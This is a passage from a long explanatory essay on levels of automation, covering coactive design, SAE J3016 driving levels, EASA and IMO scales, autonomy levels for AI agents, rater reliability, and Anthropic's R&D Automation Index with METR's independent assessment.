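| Find the handle | Not enough ability: measures shapes but can't tell a handle from a bracket | Essential: marks the handle in the picture |
| Grip the handle | Able but not fully reliable | More reliable: checks and corrects the hand's position |
| Turn the handle and pull without falling | Able | Impossible: corrections arrive too late |
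| Walk through | Able | More efficient: points out the shortest clear path |

The designer also fills in a table with the roles reversed. The operator can find the handle without help, so the designer needn't spend months teaching the robot to recognise handles. The operator can't keep the robot balanced at all, so the designer has to make its balance dependable. The operator can steer the hand, but not fully reliably, because she can't easily tell which positions the arm can reach. The robot could help by showing her. Either party can position the hand, so it makes sense to support both arrangements in case one fails.

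Suppose the designer decides to let the operator correct the robot's grip. The requirements follow from that choice:

- **Observability** means that each party can see what matters about the other's state and about the task. The operator needs a view in which the hand doesn't hide the handle.
- **Predictability** means that each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. She needs to see where the hand will go before it moves.
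- **Directability** means that each party can influence what the other does. She needs to be able to move the target, and the robot needs to be able to ask her for help.

A drawing of the robot's hand on her screen might meet most of these requirements on its own. It would show the planned grip, and she could drag it to a better place. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough information and control for the chosen relationships, rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

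Suppose the developers combine all four steps into a single "open door" command. The robot does more by itself, so its level of automation rises. But the operator can no longer check the grip before the robot pulls. If the hand has missed the handle, the robot may pull at nothing and fall over. The table shows where the danger is by listing gripping as an unreliable step that the operator can improve.

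### The defenders' reply

A defender of levels can object that all this work tells us about only one robot and one door. With a faster connection or a better camera, the designer would have to revise the table. Someone choosing between two infusion pumps wants to know which will leave nurses less prepared for a failure, and a coactive analysis offers no general rule for predicting that. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised very detailed versions of levels for describing only unique cases, and this applies at least as strongly to interdependence tables.

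Johnson and colleagues claimed in 2011 that interdependence has "a great deal of predictive power". They demonstrated this only within a single design, where it predicts that an operator who can't see the options can't correct the choice. That helps the person building the system, but it can't be used to estimate how often the operator would have corrected the choice, or how much worse the system will perform without her corrections. The lumberjack effect is at least a claim about automation in general, which experimenters can test across many systems.

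The critics can respond that a designer builds one system at a time, so a correct analysis of that system is more useful than a general prediction that may not apply to it. But whether the analysis is correct depends on the designer's judgment. One engineer might rate the robot's grip as reliable when another would not, and Johnson and colleagues report no test of whether different designers produce the same table. Raters face a similar problem of construct validity when they assign levels of automation.

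### Evidence from a robot competition

The main evidence for coactive design in practice comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross difficult ground, connect a hose and drive a car. Twenty-six teams qualified. The institute's team, which had used coactive design, came first with 52 out of 60 points, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39.

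The hose task produced a real version of the "open door" problem. The team recorded a successful sequence of movements for grasping and lifting the hose, and had the robot replay it. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let her preview and approve each step. Any error still meant starting again, so they also let her change, repeat or skip steps.

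In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 of these scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight by trying again or using another method. The operator gave 99% of her arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. For the remaining 1% she controlled individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without that option. A team that aimed for the highest level of automation might well have removed joint control.

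These details fit the claim that supporting several ways of working together makes a system more resilient, but they don't show that the method produced the institute's result. The teams differed in their programmers, operators and software, and the institute's team had put a great deal of effort into making its robot walk reliably. The robot fell 12 times, tied with Worcester's for the fewest falls among the nine teams in the published results, so better walking might explain some of the institute's lead over most of the other teams, though not over Worcester.

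The people who ran this trial had also invented the method, and they acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. They mention an earlier experiment of their own in which design choices affected performance, but that result doesn't show that coactive design leads to better choices. A direct test would give similar teams the same robot and the same amount of time, have some use coactive design and others use levels of automation, and compare the resulting systems on problems that neither group had seen. Johnson and colleagues report no such comparison.

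## The case for levels as a shared vocabulary

Defenders and critics of levels disagree about whether knowing a system's level helps anyone design it. People who hold the third position take no side and claim only that levels let engineers, regulators and users refer to the same thing. For that purpose, levels have to make clear what a nurse and her pump, for example, are each supposed to do, but they don't have to predict how quickly she will react when the pump fails.

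Cars show why people need such a vocabulary. Some people call a car "self-driving" only if it has no driver, others if someone is sitting at the wheel but not driving, and others if software does any part of the driving. A law on self-driving cars could therefore apply only to driverless taxis or to any car with adaptive cruise control. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, recommends against using the term because its meaning varies. It also avoids "autonomous", which some people reserve for cars that can drive anywhere and others use for every level of automation.

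### How SAE assigns a level

SAE divides driving into two jobs: controlling the car's steering and speed, and watching the road and responding to events. A third job, the fallback, arises when the automation can't go on driving normally because something has failed or the car is about to leave the conditions the automation was designed for. SAE calls those conditions, which might include certain roads, speeds or weather, the operational design domain.

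An engineer can find a feature's level by asking five questions:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0. (The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment.)
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens? If the driver has to complete that job, it is at Level 2.
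4. Does it also perform the fallback? If it relies on a person for this, even occasionally, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work only in certain conditions? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
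| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" means wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in that region, so a Level 5 car may still pull over in a blizzard.

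Suppose a car can do all the driving in slow motorway traffic and signals the person at the wheel to take over when the traffic clears. The feature is at Level 4 if the car can always bring itself to a safe stop when that person doesn't respond, and at Level 3 if it can do so only where the road has a clear shoulder. The same car might also have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking, so the level describes the feature in use, not the car.

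SAE International describes the levels in J3016 as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". They impose no requirements, and a feature's level doesn't show that it is unsafe. SAE also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, so the numbers are names and Level 4 isn't better than Level 3. The degree of automation, by contrast, is useful only if the order of its ranks means something. J3016 would be no worse as a vocabulary even if experiments showed that the lumberjack effect doesn't exist.

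Levels also record what the manufacturer intended. SAE doesn't think any set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so manufacturers assign it based on what they know of the design. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the fallback, because the level describes her role rather than predicting what will happen on the road. If falling asleep ended that role, we couldn't say she had neglected it.

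SAE acknowledges that its levels simplify by combining two separate matters, who does the driving and where the feature works. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A full description therefore has to give both the level and the operational design domain.

### Keeping the vocabulary up to date

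People also need to use the same edition. SAE first issued J3016 in 2014 and lists an April 2021 revision as its latest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes an equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The British standards body, BSI, lists that text as current but under review, and the German body, DIN, lists a successor in preparation.

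Revisions can change what the terms in J3016 cover. The 2021 edition allows for a Level 3 vehicle with nobody on board if a remote person is ready to take over. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, treat the document's history as a record of what people in the field have learned. In an interview for SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee responsible compared J3016 to a constitution, with more detailed definitions left to other documents.

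Other organisations can then use the levels to say what their own documents cover. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme run by an SAE affiliate, published guidance on training people who assist driverless cars remotely. The guidance describes this work as support for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 (AVSC, 2026). A reader who knows J3016 can tell that these cars perform their own fallback, so the remote assistants have a different job from someone who must take over in an emergency.

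### Levels for aircraft and ships

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar scale for artificial intelligence. EASA (2026) bases its four levels on the relationship between the system and the person using it:

- At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with a user or any link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
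- At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

If a hospital borrowed this scale, the alerting, diagnosing and recommending pumps would all be at Level 1, and the acting pump would be at Level 2 if the nurse oversaw it. The scale is too coarse for comparing the first three pumps, but an applicant can use it to find which guidance to read. EASA's existing guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed new issue that adds Level 3, with comments due by 12 August, and in September it still described the issue as proposed.

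The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, developed four degrees of autonomy for ships while reviewing its rules. The degrees are automated decision support, remote control with crew aboard, remote control without crew aboard, and full autonomy. The second and third differ only in whether crew are aboard, so a regulator can use the distinction to determine who could put out a fire, but not how capable the software is.

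On 21 May 2026, IMO (2026) announced that it had adopted its first safety code for these ships. According to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), the code applies to large cargo ships trading internationally, took effect on 1 July, and is voluntary for at least two years. The shipping news site gCaptain describes it as covering the four degrees. But the definition quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) refers to a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". It contains no numbers, so a ship could meet it without anyone assigning the ship a degree.

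Even this looser vocabulary has caused trouble. The code requires human oversight and control, which seems to contradict the proposed text's definition of an autonomous ship, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out.

### A scale for AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing websites or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the agent's user. It illustrates each level with the same agent and the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

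| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the agent does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further |
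| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on important actions | Picks a format for the report and asks for confirmation |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | Produces the whole report alone |

Feng and colleagues intend their scale to help developers decide how much autonomy to give an agent. They argue that developers can make this decision separately from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent can still ask before every action, while a simple one that only does calculations can run all day unsupervised. Like SAE, they call their levels descriptive rather than prescriptive.

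They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's level. A developer would submit the agent, with evidence of how it behaves, to an outside body such as a government institute. That body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed.

To test an agent, evaluators would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it succeeded often enough, they would rate it at Level 5. If not, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then advise it, and so on, until it reached the required success rate. This procedure partly measures capability. If two agents were built to work alone and had the same controls, the less capable one would get a lower level because it needed help. SAE avoids this problem by having manufacturers declare the intended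 roles, but a body that issues certificates can't rely on the developer's declaration alone.

There is also more than one vocabulary for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify them, covers Feng and colleagues' scale and an earlier one by Morris and colleagues (2023). It describes the "consultant" on the earlier scale as the AI, which contributes when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, whom the agent calls on. Two engineers who agree to build a "consultant" could therefore build nearly opposite products unless they also agree on which scale to use.

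### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as operating without the user's involvement, so an agent on their scale can gain autonomy only if the user does less. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects that trade-off. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that one-dimensional levels of automation lead designers to assume that more automation must mean less human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low.

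| | Low computer automation | High computer automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Music box | Airbag |

A pianist controls every note, while the owner of a music box can do little more than wind it up. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide whether to inflate it. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can check the result and change the settings before taking the picture.

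The manufacturer of the acting pump could use this distinction. One version might halve the dose and notify the nurse. Another might also let her set the limits in advance, see why it acted and restore the old dose with one button. Both are at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the second gives her much more control. Researchers who favour interdependence would call it easier to observe and direct.

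Whether the two dimensions are always independent is less clear. The camera's owner controls what is in the picture while the camera controls the focus, so part of the apparent combination of high human control and high automation comes from adding up different functions. Giving each function its own level would show the same thing. The override is harder to fit into such a scheme because it gives the person and the machine authority over the same function, the focus. Shneiderman also goes beyond naming by recommending that designers usually aim for high levels of both, though he accepts that some systems, such as airbags, need to act without people.

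### When people read the labels as advice

The main objection to the vocabulary view is that people don't treat levels as mere names. SAE can insist that Level 4 isn't better than Level 3, but it numbered the levels from 0 to 5 and called the last one "full". The headline of an August 2026 article on the technology site Engadget, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026), goes on to ask what it takes to be a Level 5. That makes Level 5 sound like the next goal for Waymo's driverless taxis. Yet the two levels differ only in whether the feature is limited to certain conditions, and a taxi company may have no reason to serve every road in the country. The US military services made a similar mistake when they turned levels into road maps.

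Researchers, too, can treat descriptive levels as rules. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, counted the skills, rules and knowledge that drivers need at each SAE level. They noted that SAE calls its levels descriptive, but still counted SAE's definitions as extra rules for drivers to follow.

Heikoop and Hagenzieker also questioned whether people can do what the definitions expect of them. In the edition they used, as in the current one, a person has to take over from a Level 3 feature when prompted. They considered it misplaced to expect this person to perform like someone who had been driving manually, because unused skills deteriorate. A manufacturer that builds a Level 3 car depends on people being able to fill this role, though SAE could answer that it only describes the role and doesn't promise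 that anyone can fill it. Giving the role an official name can also make it look more workable than anyone has shown it to be.

Something similar has happened with AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and adds that higher levels demand more rigorous controls. That doesn't follow from the scale, though it may be sensible policy. For example, Feng and colleagues consider a Level 5 agent that can make money by itself about as risky as a Level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve".

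### What drivers make of levels and names

Levels also appear in advertising, where buyers can take them as promises. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9 smart driving". J3016 rules out fractional levels because they blur the division of roles. A buyer could easily think 2.9 means the car almost drives itself, but with any Level 2 system the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

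Three members of a family died in Jiangxi in October 2025 when a car in an assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down trailer, City News Service reports. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. The article doesn't say how the car had been advertised, so we can't conclude from the crash that a label misled the driver.

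Surveys isolate the effect of names better. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported a survey of about 2,000 drivers that covered five Level 2 systems and gave people only the product names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Harms and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers also feel less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contains "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". Both results concern what people believe or feel, and owners may learn a car's limits by using it.

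A defender of J3016 can point out that none of these names comes from SAE. All five systems Teoh studied were Level 2, so a driver who knew what that meant would have known to keep watching the road in each of them. On this view, the surveys support using the levels more.

However, SAE lists media and public discourse among the uses J3016 should serve, so it can't dismiss public misunderstanding by saying that it wrote the document for engineers. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the taxonomy, found that it spreads through the media and plays a part in vehicle purchases. SAE has tried to make the levels easier for the public to understand with a chart, described in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, that uses blue and green to separate features that need human supervision from those that don't. That distinction is more useful than six numbers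 to a driver who wants to know whether she may look away from the road, although at Level 3 she must still be ready to take over.

China's new standard for Level 3 and 4 cars, which takes effect in July 2027, keeps the levels but requires manufacturers to explain more than the number. Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* reports that manufacturers will have to use the manual, their websites and the cars' screens to explain the level, what the system can and can't do, and the driver's role.

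## Whether systems can be placed reliably on a scale

Levels can be used for prediction or as a vocabulary only if different people assign the same level to the same system. Prediction also depends on the order of the levels.

### Why adding up the stages doesn't work

The degree of automation can't rank a system with a high level of automation at an early stage against one with a low level at a later stage. An obvious remedy is to add up each system's levels across the stages and compare the totals.

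Suppose the pump manufacturer builds a forecasting pump, which calculates the chance that the patient will be over-sedated within half an hour. The nurse cannot follow or adjust the calculation, and the pump suggests no response. Its analysis is at level 5 of the six levels that the Airbus researchers defined for each stage. The recommending pump reaches only level 2 for analysis, but it also suggests a dose.

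| Pump | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation | Total | Total after renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Recommending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The forecasting pump ranks ahead on the first total. But the levels are only ordinal, so any other numbers in the same order describe them equally well. If we renumber levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the recommending pump ranks ahead instead. The acting pump ranks above the recommending pump under any numbering that keeps the order, because it is at least as high at every stage.

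The totals would be meaningful if researchers knew how far apart the levels were and how many steps of analysis equalled one step of selection. They could try to estimate this from people's performance, for instance by giving more weight to the steps that most reduce nurses' situation awareness. But the scores would then be based partly on loss of awareness, so researchers couldn't use the same data to show that more automation reduces awareness. They would have to test the weights on other devices.

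### The 1998 Halden scenarios

Someone also has to assign the levels. In 1998, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway, ran an experiment on types of automation in a simulated control room. They used scenarios that differed in both automation and complexity, instead of varying the automation within one scenario, because they believed that levels and tasks were too closely linked in real plants to separate without producing artificial results. A difference in performance might therefore have come from the scenario rather than the automation.

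Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, later asked whether these experts could have been wrong. They tried to check the classifications against records of what the plant's automatic devices had done:

- Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the current situation.
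- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep operating values within preset bounds.
- Protections do the same for values critical to safety.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

The data for each scenario included the number of devices involved, how long the devices were active, and how often and for how long operators replaced them with manual work. Several indexes combined these figures. One added the activity of controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the manual replacements. Another did the same with durations. Others mixed the two, ignored manual work, or treated each kind of device separately.

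Two invented scenarios show how much the choice of index can matter. In one, many devices act briefly during a disturbance, and in the other, a few controllers run steadily for hours.

| | Disturbance | Steady running |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic activations | 30 | 6 |
| Total time active | 5 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Manual replacements | 4 | 2 |
| Total manual time | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Index by count | 26 | 4 |
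| Index by duration | −15 | 230 |

The disturbance is more automated when measured by count, but the steady running is more automated when measured by duration. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same problem with the real records. None of their calculations matched the experts' classification, and they could produce almost any classification by choosing a suitable index. Their pessimistic interpretation was that levels might be an abstraction with no basis in reality.

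That goes further than the evidence. The records measure how busy the devices were, whereas levels are supposed to measure how much authority they have. A protection that shuts down a reactor without anyone's approval may act for only a few seconds, yet it has complete authority over that decision. A sound scale could therefore give different results from all of these indexes. The experts may also have classified the scenarios well, but Jamieson and Skraaning report no second panel to check their classifications.

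The reanalysis more seriously undermines the idea that engineers can settle a disputed level by consulting the plant's data. Each scenario involved several kinds of device with different authority, so assigning an overall level required a method of combining them, and the records gave no reason to prefer one method over another. In their reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning describe the same difficulty in the process industries generally. They call assigning such mixtures of devices to ordinal levels "a speculative endeavour".

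### Airlines that gave up their levels

Airlines have tried to use levels in daily work. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, an American working group, interviewed airlines for *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). Several had started with rigid definitions that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and in flight, several concluded that the hierarchy didn't exist, because pilots select automated features independently and in different combinations. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

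The working group names four such features. The autopilot flies the aircraft, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it, the autothrottle controls engine power, and the flight management system works out the route. If we treat them as independent switches, which simplifies a real cockpit, there are 16 combinations and 120 ways to pair them. In 65 of these pairs, one combination has every feature of the other plus at least one more, so it clearly has more automation. In the other 55, each combination has a feature the other lacks. A scale that adds one feature at a time has five levels, including the one with everything off, so 11 combinations have no place on it.

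The four-stage model can order some of the 55. For example, an autopilot implements actions, so it belongs to a later stage than a flight director, which only recommends them. But the model can't rank an autopilot alone above or below an autothrottle alone, since both implement actions and they control different things.

Whether levels can be ranked matters when airlines base instructions on them. Some airlines required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances, but a pilot can't follow that instruction if neither of two combinations ranks higher than the other. Some also told pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off. The working group considered that instruction too simple, because in some aircraft it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and keep the automatic control of thrust.

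The working group based its finding on interviews and other references. It says only that "several" airlines changed their policies and doesn't report whether pilots flew better afterwards. Still, these airlines had a practical reason to make their levels work and had tried them on real flights. The slides *Safety and Automation in Aviation* conclude more mildly that levels are useful for communicating ideas about automated systems but can be hard to put into practice.

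The drilling engineers' verdict is less informative about reliability. They might have agreed on the level of every drilling machine and still found that knowing it didn't help them build one. Their technical section had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels before the 2014 workshop, where nobody reported finding them useful. When Jamieson asked whether he had understood correctly, the speaker replied that the section considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

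### What J3016 leaves out

A standards body can make systems easier to place by narrowing what the scale covers. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition of J3016 excluded emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though braking and steering are part of the driving task it describes. They accept that this may be a useful simplification, but question how well such an abstraction can guide design and regulation.

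Because of the exclusion, raters don't have to weigh a brief intervention against continuous control. They don't have to decide, for example, how a car that brakes by itself once a year to avoid a collision ranks against one that adjusts its speed throughout every journey. But the level also doesn't show whether a car has emergency braking, which might save the driver's life, so a buyer or regulator has to get that information elsewhere.

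Narrowing the scale also means that raters have to decide which systems it covers. The word "sustained" easily enough separates a car that nudges the steering when it is about to leave its lane from one that corrects the steering continuously to stay in the middle. It is less helpful for a car that makes small corrections every few seconds, a case that SAE would leave to the manufacturer.

Kaber calls the SAE standard, J3016, a social construct. On that view, SAE defined the levels much as a legislature defines classes of driving licence, so they cannot be wrong about some hidden quantity of automation in a car. The levels can still fail if people who know the rules and the car assign it to different ones, but testing for agreement is simpler than showing that a scale measures something in nature.

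### How often raters agree

To run that test, researchers can't simply count how often raters agree, because people who use one level most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

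Two raters can agree on most systems largely by chance if they both put most of them at the same level. Suppose two engineers classify 100 driving features, each assigns 80 to Level 2 and 20 to Level 3, and they agree on 74. If they had assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 68 on average, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor.

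Researchers have published few such tests for any taxonomy of levels, despite decades of argument over what levels predict. The Halden panel doesn't provide one, because its three experts classified scenarios as a team and produced only one set of answers. The Airbus researchers acknowledge that experts struggle with some levels, and there is disagreement over whether an alert counts as acquisition or analysis. Both suggest that classification may be unreliable, but neither shows how often raters would disagree about ordinary systems. Until someone measures this, a weak relation between levels and performance could mean either that levels have little effect or that researchers assigned them badly.

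### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has applied levels of automation to the work of a whole organisation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measures that would let the public follow how fast AI companies are developing AI. One is a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI.

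According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

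Claude led less than 1% of the work Anthropic measured in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The everyday meaning of "leads" can mislead people, since a person still sets the task and supervises it. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, uses "drives" instead, which makes the person's part even harder to see.

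Epoch AI presents its work as a first attempt. Its researchers listed more than sixty AI research tasks, drawn from a literature review and brainstorming, then rated each from 0 to 5 on how far they thought current AI automated it. Anthropic had its own models make the ratings for its index, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

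The boundary between AL3 and AL4 has a large effect on the result. A rater has to distinguish "large portions" of a task from "most" of it, and close direction from supervision. Since more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, at least 64% was at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up to AL4, Claude's share would rise to about 32%.

Any such share also depends on how the rater divides up the work. Suppose people lead 74 tasks and AI leads 26. If the rater splits each of the AI's tasks into three because the AI recorded its steps separately, the AI leads 78 of 152 tasks, and its share rises from 26% to 51% even though it did the same work.

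If the same rater applied the same standard in both months, a constant bias could hardly make almost no change since February look like a rise of 25 percentage points. But the standard might have drifted, for instance if employees had begun to give Claude more of the credit when describing their work on Slack. To check this, people who had seen neither the models' ratings nor the dates could rate a sample of records from both months.

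The August figure seems to be the latest, but in November METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence on a related question. It spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

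This makes it more plausible that AI was doing a growing share of the work, but it can't confirm the 26% figure. Models might improve twice as fast whether Claude led a tenth or half of the work. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, so measures of AI's contribution to research differ widely even within one company. The Indian Express also reports that much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. A supervised assistant could still be at AL4, but few readers would guess that from the word "leads".

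Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

A second review came closer to a disagreement between raters. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The threshold isn't a level on the index, but raters face a similar problem in deciding from complicated evidence whether an AI system is above or below it.

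Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor measures such as the index. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish has also promised the company's own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A new figure from the same models would extend the trend, but independent ratings of the same records would better show whether different raters understand the levels in the same way.

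### Comparing two versions of one system

Defenders of levels can accept many of these problems and still use a scale to compare versions of the same system. A designer usually wants to know whether the next version of an infusion pump has more automation than the current one, and most of the pump will be the same in both. She seldom needs to rank the pump against a nuclear plant.

Comparing two versions of the same pump removes several sources of error, because raters need only agree on whether a change raises or lowers the level of automation. Two engineers might disagree about whether an alert belongs to acquisition or analysis, but if both versions have the same alert, the disagreement doesn't affect which version ranks higher. They might also place the whole pump at different levels and still agree that letting it change the dose by itself raises its level.

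The reply works best when a new version only adds automation, but real revisions often remove some too. The manufacturer might let the pump reduce the dose automatically but remove its diagnosis because nurses found it confusing. The new version would have more automation of implementation and less of analysis, so the ordinal problem would return. The airlines had the same problem within a single cockpit, where pilots could turn one feature on and another off.

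Comparisons over time also require the mix of tasks to stay similar. If Anthropic's researchers took on many more small experiments that suited Claude, Claude's share of the work could rise even if it led the same proportion of each kind of task as before. The company could check this by comparing February with August within each kind of task.

This defence helps regulators less, because they have to classify products from competing manufacturers. If one manufacturer's engineers place their pump at level 5 and another's place an identical pump at level 6, each company can still track its own revisions correctly. But a hospital that reads the two labels will think it is choosing between a pump that waits for the nurse's approval and one that acts unless the nurse objects.

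## What the pooled experiments show about higher automation

Most experiments on degrees of automation compare versions of one system, which avoids the hardest problems of ranking, but their results have still conflicted. In some, more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Others found no such trade-off, and Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment seemed to favour intermediate levels. Many of the experiments were too small to be conclusive on their own.

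In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 of these experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Researchers were still basing predictions on it in 2025. It firmly supports the idea that more automation improves routine performance, but gives much weaker support to the idea that more automation makes people worse at taking over from the machine.

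### How Onnasch and her colleagues pooled the results

The researchers looked for experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, Onnasch ranked the conditions by the three postulates, with manual control always at 0, and Wickens and Manzey checked her rankings. No experiment included a pair of conditions that couldn't be ranked by the postulates. The researchers don't report how closely independent raters would have agreed on the rankings.

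The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as how long people took to identify a fault, how often they made the right decision, or how far a process strayed from its target. Onnasch and her colleagues counted all of these as routine performance when the automation was working. For situation awareness, they combined answers to direct questions with errors suggesting that people had lost track of the system.

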